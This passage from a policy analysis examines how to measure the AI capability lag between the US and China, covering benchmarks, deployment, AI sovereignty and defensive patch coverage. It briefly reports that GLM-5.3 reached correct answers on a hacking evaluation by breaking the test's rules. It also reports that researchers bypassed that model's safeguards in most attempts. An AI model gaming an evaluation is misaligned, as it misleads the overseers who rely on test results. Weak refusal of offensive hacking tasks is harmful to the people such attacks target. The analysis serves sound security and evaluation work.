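The lag may be about to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility of a nine-month gap because of export controls and American companies' efforts to stop Chinese developers copying their models. Only a few months earlier, trends had pointed the other way. In Mozilla's figures, the task length that open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, fast enough to catch the closed models in about 11 months. Dborin, in *Prediction*, used past lags to forecast a frontier open model for 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. A drafter should base the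 clause on the measured lag and treat forecasts in either direction as a reason to measure it often.

### Why points and months disagree

Scores on a benchmark tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as models run out of tasks to fail. Suppose a developer's score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.2t))

Here t is in months, and the developer reaches 50 per cent when t is zero. A second developer follows the same curve exactly six months later. (The gaps below come from unrounded scores.)

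| t for the leader | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in points | Gap as share of leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.6 | 35.4 | 29.1 | 45% |
| 12 | 91.7 | 76.9 | 14.8 | 16% |
| 15 | 95.3 | 85.8 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 18 | 97.3 | 91.7 | 5.7 | 6% |
| 21 | 98.5 | 95.3 | 3.3 | 3% |
| 24 | 99.2 | 97.3 | 1.8 | 2% |

The follower's time lag never shortens, but the gap shrinks from 29 points to under 2. Between months 12 and 21 the percentages are 16, 10, 6 and 3, close to the 15, 9, 6 and 3 per cent that Bloomberg Intelligence reported over 2026. The resemblance doesn't prove that China failed to gain ground, and an index that keeps adding harder tasks is less affected by this. But a falling percentage alone can't show that the lag in capability is shrinking.

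The estimates in months are less dramatic. AISI found that open models' lag in hacking had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag rose slightly, from three months in its October 2025 estimate to four in the first part of 2026.

Near a test's ceiling, the lag in months also becomes hard to measure. If testers score the leader one point too low at t = 3, the estimated lag changes by about a week. At t = 24, the same mistake cuts the estimate from six months to two. A drafter should distrust both the gap in points and the lag in months near the ceiling, and ask for a harder test.

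Some language models have had nearly equal benchmark scores despite being released months apart. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored older models on a set of benchmarks from their own period, with the best result set to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5, and DeepSeek V3, released about seven months later, scored 94.1. By then, American developers had moved on to harder problems, which those benchmarks couldn't measure.

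A gap in points can also grow suddenly. In late October, Park (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the best American model on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap grew because American developers had released better models. On the separate index that Raschka used, the December gap was 31 points. A clause that allows a gap of "no more than ten points" therefore needs to name the index. It also needs to name the version, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions.

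### When the clock starts

A lag counted in months depends on which dates are chosen. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot announced the model on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November. Raschka's figures date the matching Claude model to the start of September. Kimi was therefore 52 days behind when it was announced, 64 when people could download it and 93 when Raschka calculated the lag on 3 December. A lag counted to the present day grows daily until a better rival model appears.

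If a developer releases a model every six months, and each is two months behind the frontier at release, its lag grows to eight months just before the next release. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that the interval between Moonshot's releases could stretch from six months to a year or longer if it loses access to computing power abroad. With a 12-month interval, the lag would peak at 14 months, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Other Chinese developers would probably release something in between, so the national lag would rise less. A clause should state whether it refers to the lag at release, the lag today or the average over a year.

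Unreleased models are a more serious difficulty. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If each side keeps its models back for a while, the real lag is:

real lag = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

If the best public Chinese models are three months behind the best public American ones, the United States could have a comfortable lead or none, depending on how long companies in each country hold back their best models. If American companies hold theirs back for four months and Chinese companies for one, the real lag is six months. If the delays are reversed, the two countries are level.

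Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, shows how large the effect can be. An index of publicly available models would leave it out and date its hacking skills to the first public model that matched them. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models "have now arrived". They were writing about GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) had launched in August. Z.ai took about four months to produce a model with the same kind of ability, counting from Mythos Preview's release to partners, or longer counting from the end of its training.

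A government can reduce this uncertainty for its own companies by requiring them to report when an internal model first passes a test. It can't require this of a rival, and a military laboratory that never releases its models won't appear in any index. The official should therefore report a range. For example, the rival's public models might trail American ones by three months, and American companies might hold their models back for two. If intelligence analysts think the rival might hold a model back for up to five months, the American lead could be anywhere from zero to five months.

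### Copied skills and flattering tests

A Chinese model's score also partly reflects what its developer learned from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish homegrown capability, built on China's own chips, researchers and data, from capability derived from the United States. Smuggled chips, espionage and hired staff all contribute to derived capability, but tilmanr and Schaeffer pay most attention to distillation from American models. They would instead ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down.

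Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers made wider use of distillation in November, which could undercut the limits on chip sales. The Business Times reports that better safeguards against distillation have helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. This is some evidence that distillation matters, but it comes from one unnamed person, who described the safeguards as a partial cause of the delay.

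Knowing how much a rival has copied from American models helps predict how far it will lag, but matters much less for measuring the present danger. An attacker's model is just as dangerous to a waterworks if it learned from an American one. A lead-time clause should therefore use the tested ability of the rival's models, however they got it. Only a government deciding whether it can safely slow its own companies needs to estimate how well the rival would do without copying.

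Developers can also choose tests that suit them. DeepSeek's own report put V4 about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that weren't public. In August Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had beaten two leading American models on CyberGym, which tests how well models find software flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests. Barry's combined index puts the same model six to seven months behind.

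CAISI also has an interest in the results, since it belongs to a government that wants American AI to win. NIST's announcement of CAISI's 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI's eight-month estimate agrees with work from outside government. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One likely reason is that developers train on public questions, intentionally or not. The private tests may also measure different skills, so memorised answers may not explain the whole difference.

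Models sometimes cheat on tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Irregular, a security company, tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability, the model reached some correct answers by breaking the rules of the test. Testers who record only whether an answer is right would count this as skill, so they also need to read how the model reached its answers, at least for a sample of tasks.

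### The results a security standard needs

On 23 July 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the overall gap between American and Chinese models at 6 per cent, and its analyst took the arrival of Kimi K3 as a sign that China's progress was no accident. The same day, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested the model's hacking skills on ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model a known software flaw and records how far it gets towards a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. An official worried about attacks on software would therefore have seen a gap of 44 points, even though the general figure showed near parity.

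A Chinese model can be less far behind in cybersecurity than it is overall. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind overall but only four in cybersecurity. One cybersecurity test isn't enough either, because finding a flaw, turning it into an attack and moving through a defended network are separate skills, and each index mixes them differently. In late October DeepSeek ranked second in the world on Artificial Analysis' cybersecurity test, Park reported, ten days after Epoch AI had put the best open model half a year behind.

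A drafter can choose the tests by working back from the functional criterion. If the country wants to keep attackers from cutting off its water, the relevant tests measure how well models build working attacks and complete long intrusions against the kind of equipment waterworks use. If it also fears man-made disease, it needs tests of how much a model helps with dangerous biology. The drafter can leave out maths contests and popularity votes. A general index is still useful as an early warning because, as Anthropic points out, AI may help in ways no drafter foresaw. But a jump in the index should lead to new tests rather than directly to a demand for more AI.

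The tests also need questions that developers haven't seen, enough hard tasks that no model gets close to a perfect score, and a stated budget. The budget matters because attackers can try repeatedly, and one who pays half as much per attempt can make twice as many attempts for the same money. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 cost from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more than a similar American model.

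Evaluators also have to choose which model to test. For a hostile government, the relevant model is the best one it might have, including unreleased ones. For criminals, it is the best one they can get that lacks effective safeguards. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, while the same simple techniques failed on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic benefits from that comparison, but the safety non-profit SaferAI found something similar with GLM-5.2, an older Z.ai model. It refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A closed model that is six months ahead may therefore be less useful to a criminal than an open one.

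Even a good test of the right skill can mislead if the official compares only average scores. Suppose testers collect 300 software flaws that no model has seen. The best model available to attackers turns 96 of them into working attacks, or 32 per cent. The defenders' model finds 240, or 80 per cent. If 6 of the attackers' 96 are among the 60 flaws that the defenders' model missed, attackers can still exploit those 6, despite the defenders' much higher score.

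The drafter can base the clause on that overlap: "Our defenders' model shall find at least 99 per cent of the flaws that any model available to attackers can exploit." In the example, the defenders' model finds 90 of the 96 flaws, or 94 per cent, so the country fails despite its large lead. The clause covers only whether defenders can find the flaws. How far the attackers lag behind then determines how long defenders have to repair them. Two rivals could meet this requirement at the same time, unlike a demand for a 12-month lead, because each could find the flaws in its own software with a model no better than the other's.

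## Measuring how widely AI is put to use

Deployment is a closer measure of what a country actually does with AI than computing power or test scores, which show what it could do. For example, a model that can find 99 per cent of the flaws in a waterworks' software protects nobody until engineers run it and install the fixes. Some analysts think deployment matters more than who invents the best model.

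### Invention or use

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that spreading a broadly useful technology through the economy adds more to national power than leading in a new industry. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy because, in Ding's account, it trained many ordinary engineers, who spread machine-made, interchangeable parts from industry to industry. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States spread computers through more of its economy and stayed ahead. AI, like electricity, could improve almost every industry, so on this view the country that spreads it furthest gains the most power, though that may take decades.

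In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl forecasts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in different areas. American firms, with their much larger share of the world's compute, would keep the most advanced services. Chinese firms would sell slightly weaker and cheaper AI around the world and build it into machines, factories and infrastructure. Graylin goes further in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, arguing that when Chinese models come within a few per cent of American ones at about a tenth of the price, using AI well across the economy becomes a greater advantage than building the best model. His argument is more convincing for translation and routine code than for hacking, where the British and American institutes measured a gap of 44 points.

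The opposing view is that a large enough lead in models or compute outweighs all this. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how such a lead can compound. A developer that gets its chips running sooner can train stronger models. Those models bring in more customers and revenue and help build the next generation. Earlier technologies took decades to spread, partly because people had to learn new ways of working. If AI agents can do the work themselves, a country with nine times as many chips as another could put nine times as many agents to work without training anybody. China's attention to adoption may also be partly a response to scarcity. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan attributed it to several factors, including constraints on Chinese industry.

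Both views can be right, because only some capabilities require changes across the country. An intelligence agency with fifty skilled staff could use a new hacking model to attack a foreign power grid within days, even if nobody else in the country had ever used AI. Protecting 5,000 hospitals and waterworks from that model requires people at every site. A drafter can therefore rely mainly on model tests to assess a rival's ability to carry out attacks that need few people, but should also measure deployment when assessing the country's own protection.

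### People, firms, volume and robots

The most common measure is the number of people who use AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The figure was 31.3 per cent for the United States, 16.4 per cent for China and 70.1 per cent for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which ranked first. Microsoft starts from anonymous data on the use of its own products and adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. In the next quarter the American share reached 33.0 per cent, according to ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

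China's official count is far higher. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026), citing the China Internet Network Information Center, reports that more than half the population used generative AI by the end of June. That share is of everyone in China, including children and pensioners, while Microsoft's 16.4 per cent applies only to the roughly 977 million people of working age. The gap is therefore wider in numbers of users than in percentages, because Microsoft's figure gives about 160 million users, less than a quarter of the official count.

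Microsoft's figure for China is probably much too low. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the data cover parts of China poorly and include only selected websites and apps. Graylin reports that one Chinese chatbot, ByteDance's Doubao, has more than 100 million users a day, which is hard to reconcile with a national total of 160 million a quarter. The official count may make the government's AI policy look more successful than it is, and it too can include people who use AI only occasionally.

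Counting people also leaves out the work that AI agents do. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Microsoft counted 83,000 proposed changes associated with AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold rise. Over roughly the same period, the share of the world's working-age population using AI rose only from 15.1 to 17.8 per cent.

Surveys of firms disagree at least as much. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts AI use in spring 2026 at about 37 per cent among American businesses with at least 250 employees, and at less than 20 per cent among those with four or fewer. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 per cent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used AI. Part of such a difference can come from whether a survey counts firms or their workers. An economy might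 have 900 firms of 4 people, of which 19 per cent use AI, and 100 firms of 300 people, of which 37 per cent do. About 21 per cent of its firms would then use AI, but those firms would employ 35 per cent of its workers.

People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) reports that over 30 per cent of larger Chinese manufacturers used AI by June. This is close to the American figure of 37 per cent but covers only manufacturing. Surveys using the same questions in both countries are also inconclusive. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a 2024 survey in which Chinese organisations led American ones in AI use by 83 per cent to 65, and a 2025 survey in which Greater China and North America had nearly equal rates.

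A firm that reports using AI may not be doing much with it. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Almost half of companies in China get lower returns on AI than they expected, according to a survey of 205 executives reported in Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026).

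The volume of work that models process is a closer measure of real use. Graylin reports that in April 2026 four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reports that by September Chinese models held the top six places on a global usage ranking. OpenRouter's ranking excludes requests sent directly to ChatGPT or Claude, so it favours models that developers reach through intermediaries.

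A ranking of models also doesn't show which country benefits. Bresnick counts at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that run DeepSeek's latest model for their customers, and CSIS mentions that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen model in customer service. If a hospital in Ohio runs Qwen in an American data centre, the ranking counts that use for China, even though it is American patients who benefit. China does gain influence from such use, and perhaps better models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which adoption leads to improvements and then to more adoption, with over 100,000 modified versions of Qwen already on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A standard based only on security would not count the influence, and tests of the models would measure the improvements.

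Factory robots are easier to count. CSIS gives 2,027,200 in operation in China in 2024 and 393,700 in the United States. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) describes a survey that also found China's AI impressive in the physical world. But many factory robots repeat fixed movements without any AI, and much of China's lead comes from its larger population. The table uses the working-age populations implied by CSIS's figures, about 977 million in China and 220 million in the United States.

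| Measure | United States | China | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working-age people using AI (Microsoft, early 2026) | 31.3% | 16.4% | United States |
| Number of those users | 69 million | 160 million | China |
| Organisations using generative AI (2024 survey) | 65% | 83% | China |
| Organisations using AI (2025 survey, by region) | 57% | 56% | Level |
| Factory robots (2024) | 393,700 | 2,027,200 | China |
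| Factory robots per 1,000 working-age people | 1.8 | 2.1 | China, slightly |

If the concern is a long war, the total number of robots is the more useful measure, because a country's drone output depends on how many factories it has, not how many it has per person. To judge whether ordinary workplaces have learned to use AI, the share that use it is more useful than the total, though neither figure measures whether people are safer.

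### More resilience or more targets

Ukraine is the clearest example of why civilian adoption is a poor measure of security. Microsoft puts Ukraine's share of AI users at 9.4 per cent, less than a third of the American figure. Yet Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine had shown how to build AI into drone operations and adapt it during battle, an area where the United States was still learning. Ukrainian forces learned this by fighting a war, and didn't need civilians to use chatbots. By China's official count, 76 per cent of AI users ask it questions and 48 per cent use it on pictures or videos, but these figures are weak evidence of whether the country could withstand an attack.

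Civilian use can still make a country more resilient. A power company whose engineers use AI every day can probably use it to repair software in an emergency faster than one whose engineers have never tried it. But when a service comes to depend on AI, attackers gain another way to stop it. The UAE leads the world in adoption, at 73.3 per cent by mid-2026 according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). In this year's war, Iran sent drones against data centres and publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover.

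Whether adoption helps or hurts depends largely on how many users could manage without it:

share of services at risk = share using AI × share of those users with no fallback

Suppose 70 per cent of hospitals in Country A use AI to decide which patients to see first, and one in seven of those hospitals has no fallback. An attack that stops the AI would then disrupt 10 per cent of all hospitals. In Country B only 30 per cent of hospitals use it, but half of those have no fallback, so the same attack would disrupt 15 per cent. A standard requiring at least half of hospitals to use AI would pass Country A and fail Country B, which happens to be the right result. But if Country A's hospitals dismissed the staff who knew the old procedure, the country would still pass, even though an attack could then disrupt up to 70 per cent of its hospitals.

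### How long armed forces take

Military use is closer to what a security standard needs to measure. It lags behind invention by much more than Chinese models lag behind American ones. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless from a military standpoint", because armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told it that most programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. A battlefield system needs clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may authorise what, and connections to older equipment that wasn't designed for AI.

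Graylin gives some figures. Approving a model for classified American military work can take over 12 months. He also cites reports that American planners prepared this year's operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model by then 20 months old. If each side's armed forces use models of a certain age, the lead in the field is:

lead in the field = lead in models − age of own fielded model + age of rival's fielded model

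If the United States leads China by three months in models but its forces use a 20-month-old model, Chinese forces using a 12-month-old model would be five months ahead in the field. If the Chinese model were also 20 months old, the United States would keep its three-month lead. Halving the American delay would gain 10 months, more than any lead over China that evaluators measured in 2026.

Nobody outside the Chinese armed forces can estimate the last number with much confidence. Graylin says that Chinese agencies face far fewer testing delays, partly because the government reviews models before their public release. But that review covers what a chatbot may tell the public, so it can't replace a test of whether the model works when an enemy jams the radio. Graylin also gives no dates for models in Chinese military use. The Cipher Brief reports that China is deploying autonomous drones quickly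 and using DeepSeek in efforts to modernise military health care. These reports show activity but don't give a count of units.

An old model can be adequate. Graylin himself argues that armed forces need tested models suited to the task, and the model used for Iran was evidently good enough for some planning. Age matters most where the opponent's AI improves quickly. A 20-month-old model may still sort supply orders well but miss most of the software flaws that a new one can exploit.

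The drafter also has to decide what counts as "fielded". A contract alone doesn't count, and cloud access counts only for work far from the fighting. The Cipher Brief points out that most military AI needs a connection that an enemy would quickly cut. OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives the armed forces access to its models only through the cloud, so the forces can't build the models into weapons or sensors. In March, the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works without good communications, but the project is at an early stage.

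A usable clause might read: "Nine in ten air-defence units shall be able to operate for 72 hours with an approved model less than 12 months old and no outside connection." Inspectors can check this by disconnecting 29 units chosen at random. If all 29 keep working for 72 hours, the inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that the force meets the requirement. A government can inspect its own forces this way but not a rival's, so the clause works as a functional criterion but would work poorly as a ratio comparing the two.

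### Relying on another country's AI

Many countries use AI heavily but have little of the computing power that runs it. South Korea and Australia both rank above the United States in Microsoft's figures for AI use, and Italy is only about a point below. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major, publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation in any of the three. Much of the AI that their people use must therefore run in other countries. The European Union as a whole has less than 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute.

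AI sovereignty is the extent to which a country independently controls the AI it uses. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare it to air power. A country that flies from borrowed aircraft carriers or another country's airfields can lose access to them, however good its pilots are. They propose two measures: the share of a country's AI compute that is its own, and the share of the frontier models it can use that are its own. A country with 10 units of compute at home and 30 rented abroad would score 25 per cent on the first measure.

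A country can raise the domestic share of its compute by becoming weaker. If it gets three quarters of its compute through foreign contracts, cancelling them would raise its domestic share to 100 per cent but leave it with a quarter as much compute. A security standard should instead state how much AI the country must still have after losing access to foreign compute.

A state could lose access to foreign AI in several ways. The supplier's government might restrict it, as Washington did in November with Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. An enemy might cut the cables or bomb the data centre. The company might object to how a customer uses its model, even when both are in the same country. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, but its talks with the Pentagon broke down when it refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons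 and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A foreign defence ministry would have had less influence over the company than the Pentagon did.

Rented AI counts as national capability only if the state has a copy of the weights on its own territory, chips to run it, and staff who can do so without the supplier's help. The supplier must also be unable to switch the copy off. A promise of continued service is not enough. How much AI a country can count on then depends on the emergency. For example, a small state might use 1,000 copies of various models: 700 in a foreign cloud, 200 at home under a licence that the supplier can end remotely, and 100 open-weight copies at home.

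| Emergency | Foreign cloud | Licensed copies at home | Open models at home | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals attack hospitals | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| An enemy cuts the cables abroad | 0 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| The supplier's government ends access | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| An enemy bombs the home data centres | 700 | 0 | 0 | 700 |

If essential services need 250 copies, the state has enough in every case except the third. Moving every copy home would solve that problem only if the supplier could not switch the copies off, and it would leave the state with none after the bombing. A small state therefore has a security reason to keep some of its AI abroad, preferably with more than one supplier.

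Open-weight models make the third case easier to fix, because nobody can recall a file that a country has already downloaded. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on Raschka's measure, so a state with no AI developers could still have something close to the frontier. The state would have to check a Chinese model for hidden weaknesses before trusting it with a power grid. It would also need a plan to replace the model, since a copy that nobody updates falls further behind as developers release newer ones.

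Replacing lost computing power takes longer than downloading a model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. If a supplier left on 30 days' notice and Germany had to build a replacement from scratch, Germany would go without that computing power for more than three years. A guarantee would therefore need a notice period about as long as the building time, or enough chips already in the country to run the essential services until the new site opens.

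## Measuring how much is defended

Defensive coverage is the share of an attacker's possible targets that is protected against a stated AI-enabled threat. A country could keep enough AI running to supply its essential services through any emergency and still lose its drinking water to a hacker. Coverage is closer to the purpose of a security-only standard than any count of chips, test scores or users, because it directly measures whether targets such as waterworks can withstand an attack. However, it takes far more work to measure, because someone has to inspect those targets.

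### From a named threat to a percentage

To measure coverage, officials name the threat, list the assets, decide what counts as protected, test whether the protection works, and report the share of assets protected and the worst gap.

Suppose a country of 50 million people has 800 waterworks. Its officials fear that criminals will break into the control software and stop the pumps, using the best model they can get that lacks effective safeguards. The threat has to be this specific because no inspector could tell whether a site was safe from "AI cyberattacks" in general. The officials count a waterworks as protected if its engineers have fixed every serious flaw that such a model can find and can restore the supply by hand within 48 hours.

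| Size of waterworks | Number | People served by each | Number protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 2,500,000 | 8 |
| Medium | 90 | 200,000 | 80 |
| Small | 700 | 10,000 | 680 |

Coverage is 96 per cent by number of sites but only 86 per cent by people served. An attack on one of the two unprotected large sites would cut off 5 per cent of the population, while the earlier waterworks clause allowed only 1 per cent. Protecting those two sites would raise coverage by people to 96 per cent and leave coverage by sites almost unchanged. The largest unprotected site would then be a medium one serving 0.4 per cent of the population. Criminals who hit three sites of that size at once would still cut off 1.2 per cent, so the clause should state how many simultaneous attacks the country has to withstand.

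Mock attacks on randomly chosen sites can check the overall share of sites that are defended. Inspectors should also test all ten large sites this way, because criminals won't choose targets at random.

The result depends heavily on what counts as protected. Somebody has to find a software flaw, the software's developers have to write a correction (a patch), and every user has to install it. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, meaning programs whose code anyone can read and reuse. It counts a flaw as "patched upstream" once a patch has landed, but a hospital that hasn't installed the patch is no safer. Coverage is the product of all three stages:

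coverage = share found × share patched × share installed

In the earlier example of 96 exploitable flaws, the defenders' model found 94 per cent. If developers patch 90 per cent of those and users install 65 per cent of the patches, the defenders have closed 55 per cent of the flaws. A model that finds 99 per cent would raise this to 58 per cent. Keeping the original model but raising installation to 90 per cent would close 76 per cent of the flaws, so a country in this position has more to gain from technicians than from a longer lead in AI.

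### The exposure window

The exposure window is the period in which an attacker has a capability and the defender has not yet protected against it. Suppose a company builds a model that finds software flaws unusually well, and rivals match it after six months, roughly the lag that evaluators measured in 2026. Defenders start work at once and, each month, protect a constant fraction of whatever remains. Coverage after t months is then:

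coverage = 1 − e^(−λt)

The rate λ (lambda) measures how fast the defenders work. At λ = 0.15 a month, they protect about 14 per cent of the remaining assets each month. If the government wants 95 per cent coverage, the exposure window is the time needed to reach that level minus the six-month head start.

| λ (per month) | Coverage at month six | Months to reach 95% | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
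| 0.15 | 59% | 20 | 14 months |
| 0.3 | 83% | 10 | 4 months |
| 0.5 | 95% | 6 | none |

"None" means that the country meets its target on time, though one asset in twenty is still open. To compare the rows fully, an official can add up the unprotected share from month six onwards, which gives the average time that an asset spends exposed:

average exposure = e^(−6λ) / λ

Exposure is 2.7 months at λ = 0.15, about 17 days at 0.3 and 3 days at 0.5. Doubling the speed of the slowest defenders would cut exposure by four fifths. Without faster repairs, the country would have to extend its lead over attackers from six months to nearly 17 to get the same reduction. A government asking for a lead of 12 or 24 months should first find out how fast its own hospitals and power companies install patches.

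### Why the real curve is worse

Repair records differ from the smooth curve. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion of them, which the security company Qualys supplied for Verizon's annual study of data breaches. They cover flaws that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be used by attackers. In 2025, 35 per cent of instances (each being one flaw on one system) were still unrepaired 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 per cent the year before. About 9 per cent, or 47 million instances, had no prospect of repair in the near term.

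The first month looks good compared with the example, since closing 65 per cent of the flaws in 28 days means a rate above 1 a month. But these are the most urgent flaws, and CISA lists them only when a remedy exists, so the measured time excludes finding the flaw and writing the patch. At their initial pace, organisations would have closed 95 per cent within 80 days. They can't reach that level, though, because 9 per cent of the flaws stay open.

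Old equipment is one reason defensive work gets stuck. The company that wrote a pump controller's software may no longer exist, and a power station can't shut down every week to install updates. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of power grids and water systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

Officials also can't protect equipment they don't know about. The table adds both problems to the example, assuming that 10 per cent of assets are missing from the official list and that 9 per cent of those on it can't be repaired.

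| Assumptions | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.15, no obstacles | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| λ = 0.15, 9% beyond repair | 54% | 76% | 89% |
| λ = 0.15, both problems | 49% | 68% | 80% |
| λ = 0.5, both problems | 78% | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, the defenders work fast enough to reach 95 per cent coverage in six months under ideal conditions, but their coverage never rises above 82 per cent. They would report 91 per cent, because their total also leaves out the missing assets.

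To estimate how many assets they have missed, officials can have two teams draw up lists independently. If one team lists 800 assets, the other lists 700 and 600 appear on both, the likely total is 800 × 700 / 600, or about 933. The teams have listed 900 between them, so about 33 are missing. This estimate will be too low if some assets are hard for both teams to find.

Attackers also look for the weakest point. Suppose an intruder can try 20 ways into a power company, and each is closed with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. At least one will be open in 64 per cent of such companies. To bring that share below 5 per cent, companies would have to make each entry more than 99.7 per cent secure. In practice, some of the most exposed entries are among the worst defended. Edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, sit between an organisation's network and the internet.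 According to SecurityWeek, the 2025 edition of Verizon's study found that organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the edge-device flaws examined during the year.

### Early access and slow repair in 2026

The partners that received Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 got a head start like the one in the example. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 of them, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Developers have since patched these flaws.

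Anthropic's 22 May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, with several partners finding them at over ten times their previous rate. By October, the total for April to July had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic based that number on a survey of some of the partners and expects the real one to be much higher. However, counting the flaws found shows how much work the partners have done, and they would also need to report how many they have repaired for it to show how much is defended.

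Anthropic gives better data on open-source software, which it scanned itself. By 22 May it had told maintainers, the people who look after each program, about an estimated 530 serious flaws. They had patched 75 of them, or 14 per cent. If they had received the reports a month earlier on average, the rate would be about 0.15 a month, the slowest in the example. The maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. Companies fixing their own code did better. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that is weaker than Mythos Preview at finding flaws.

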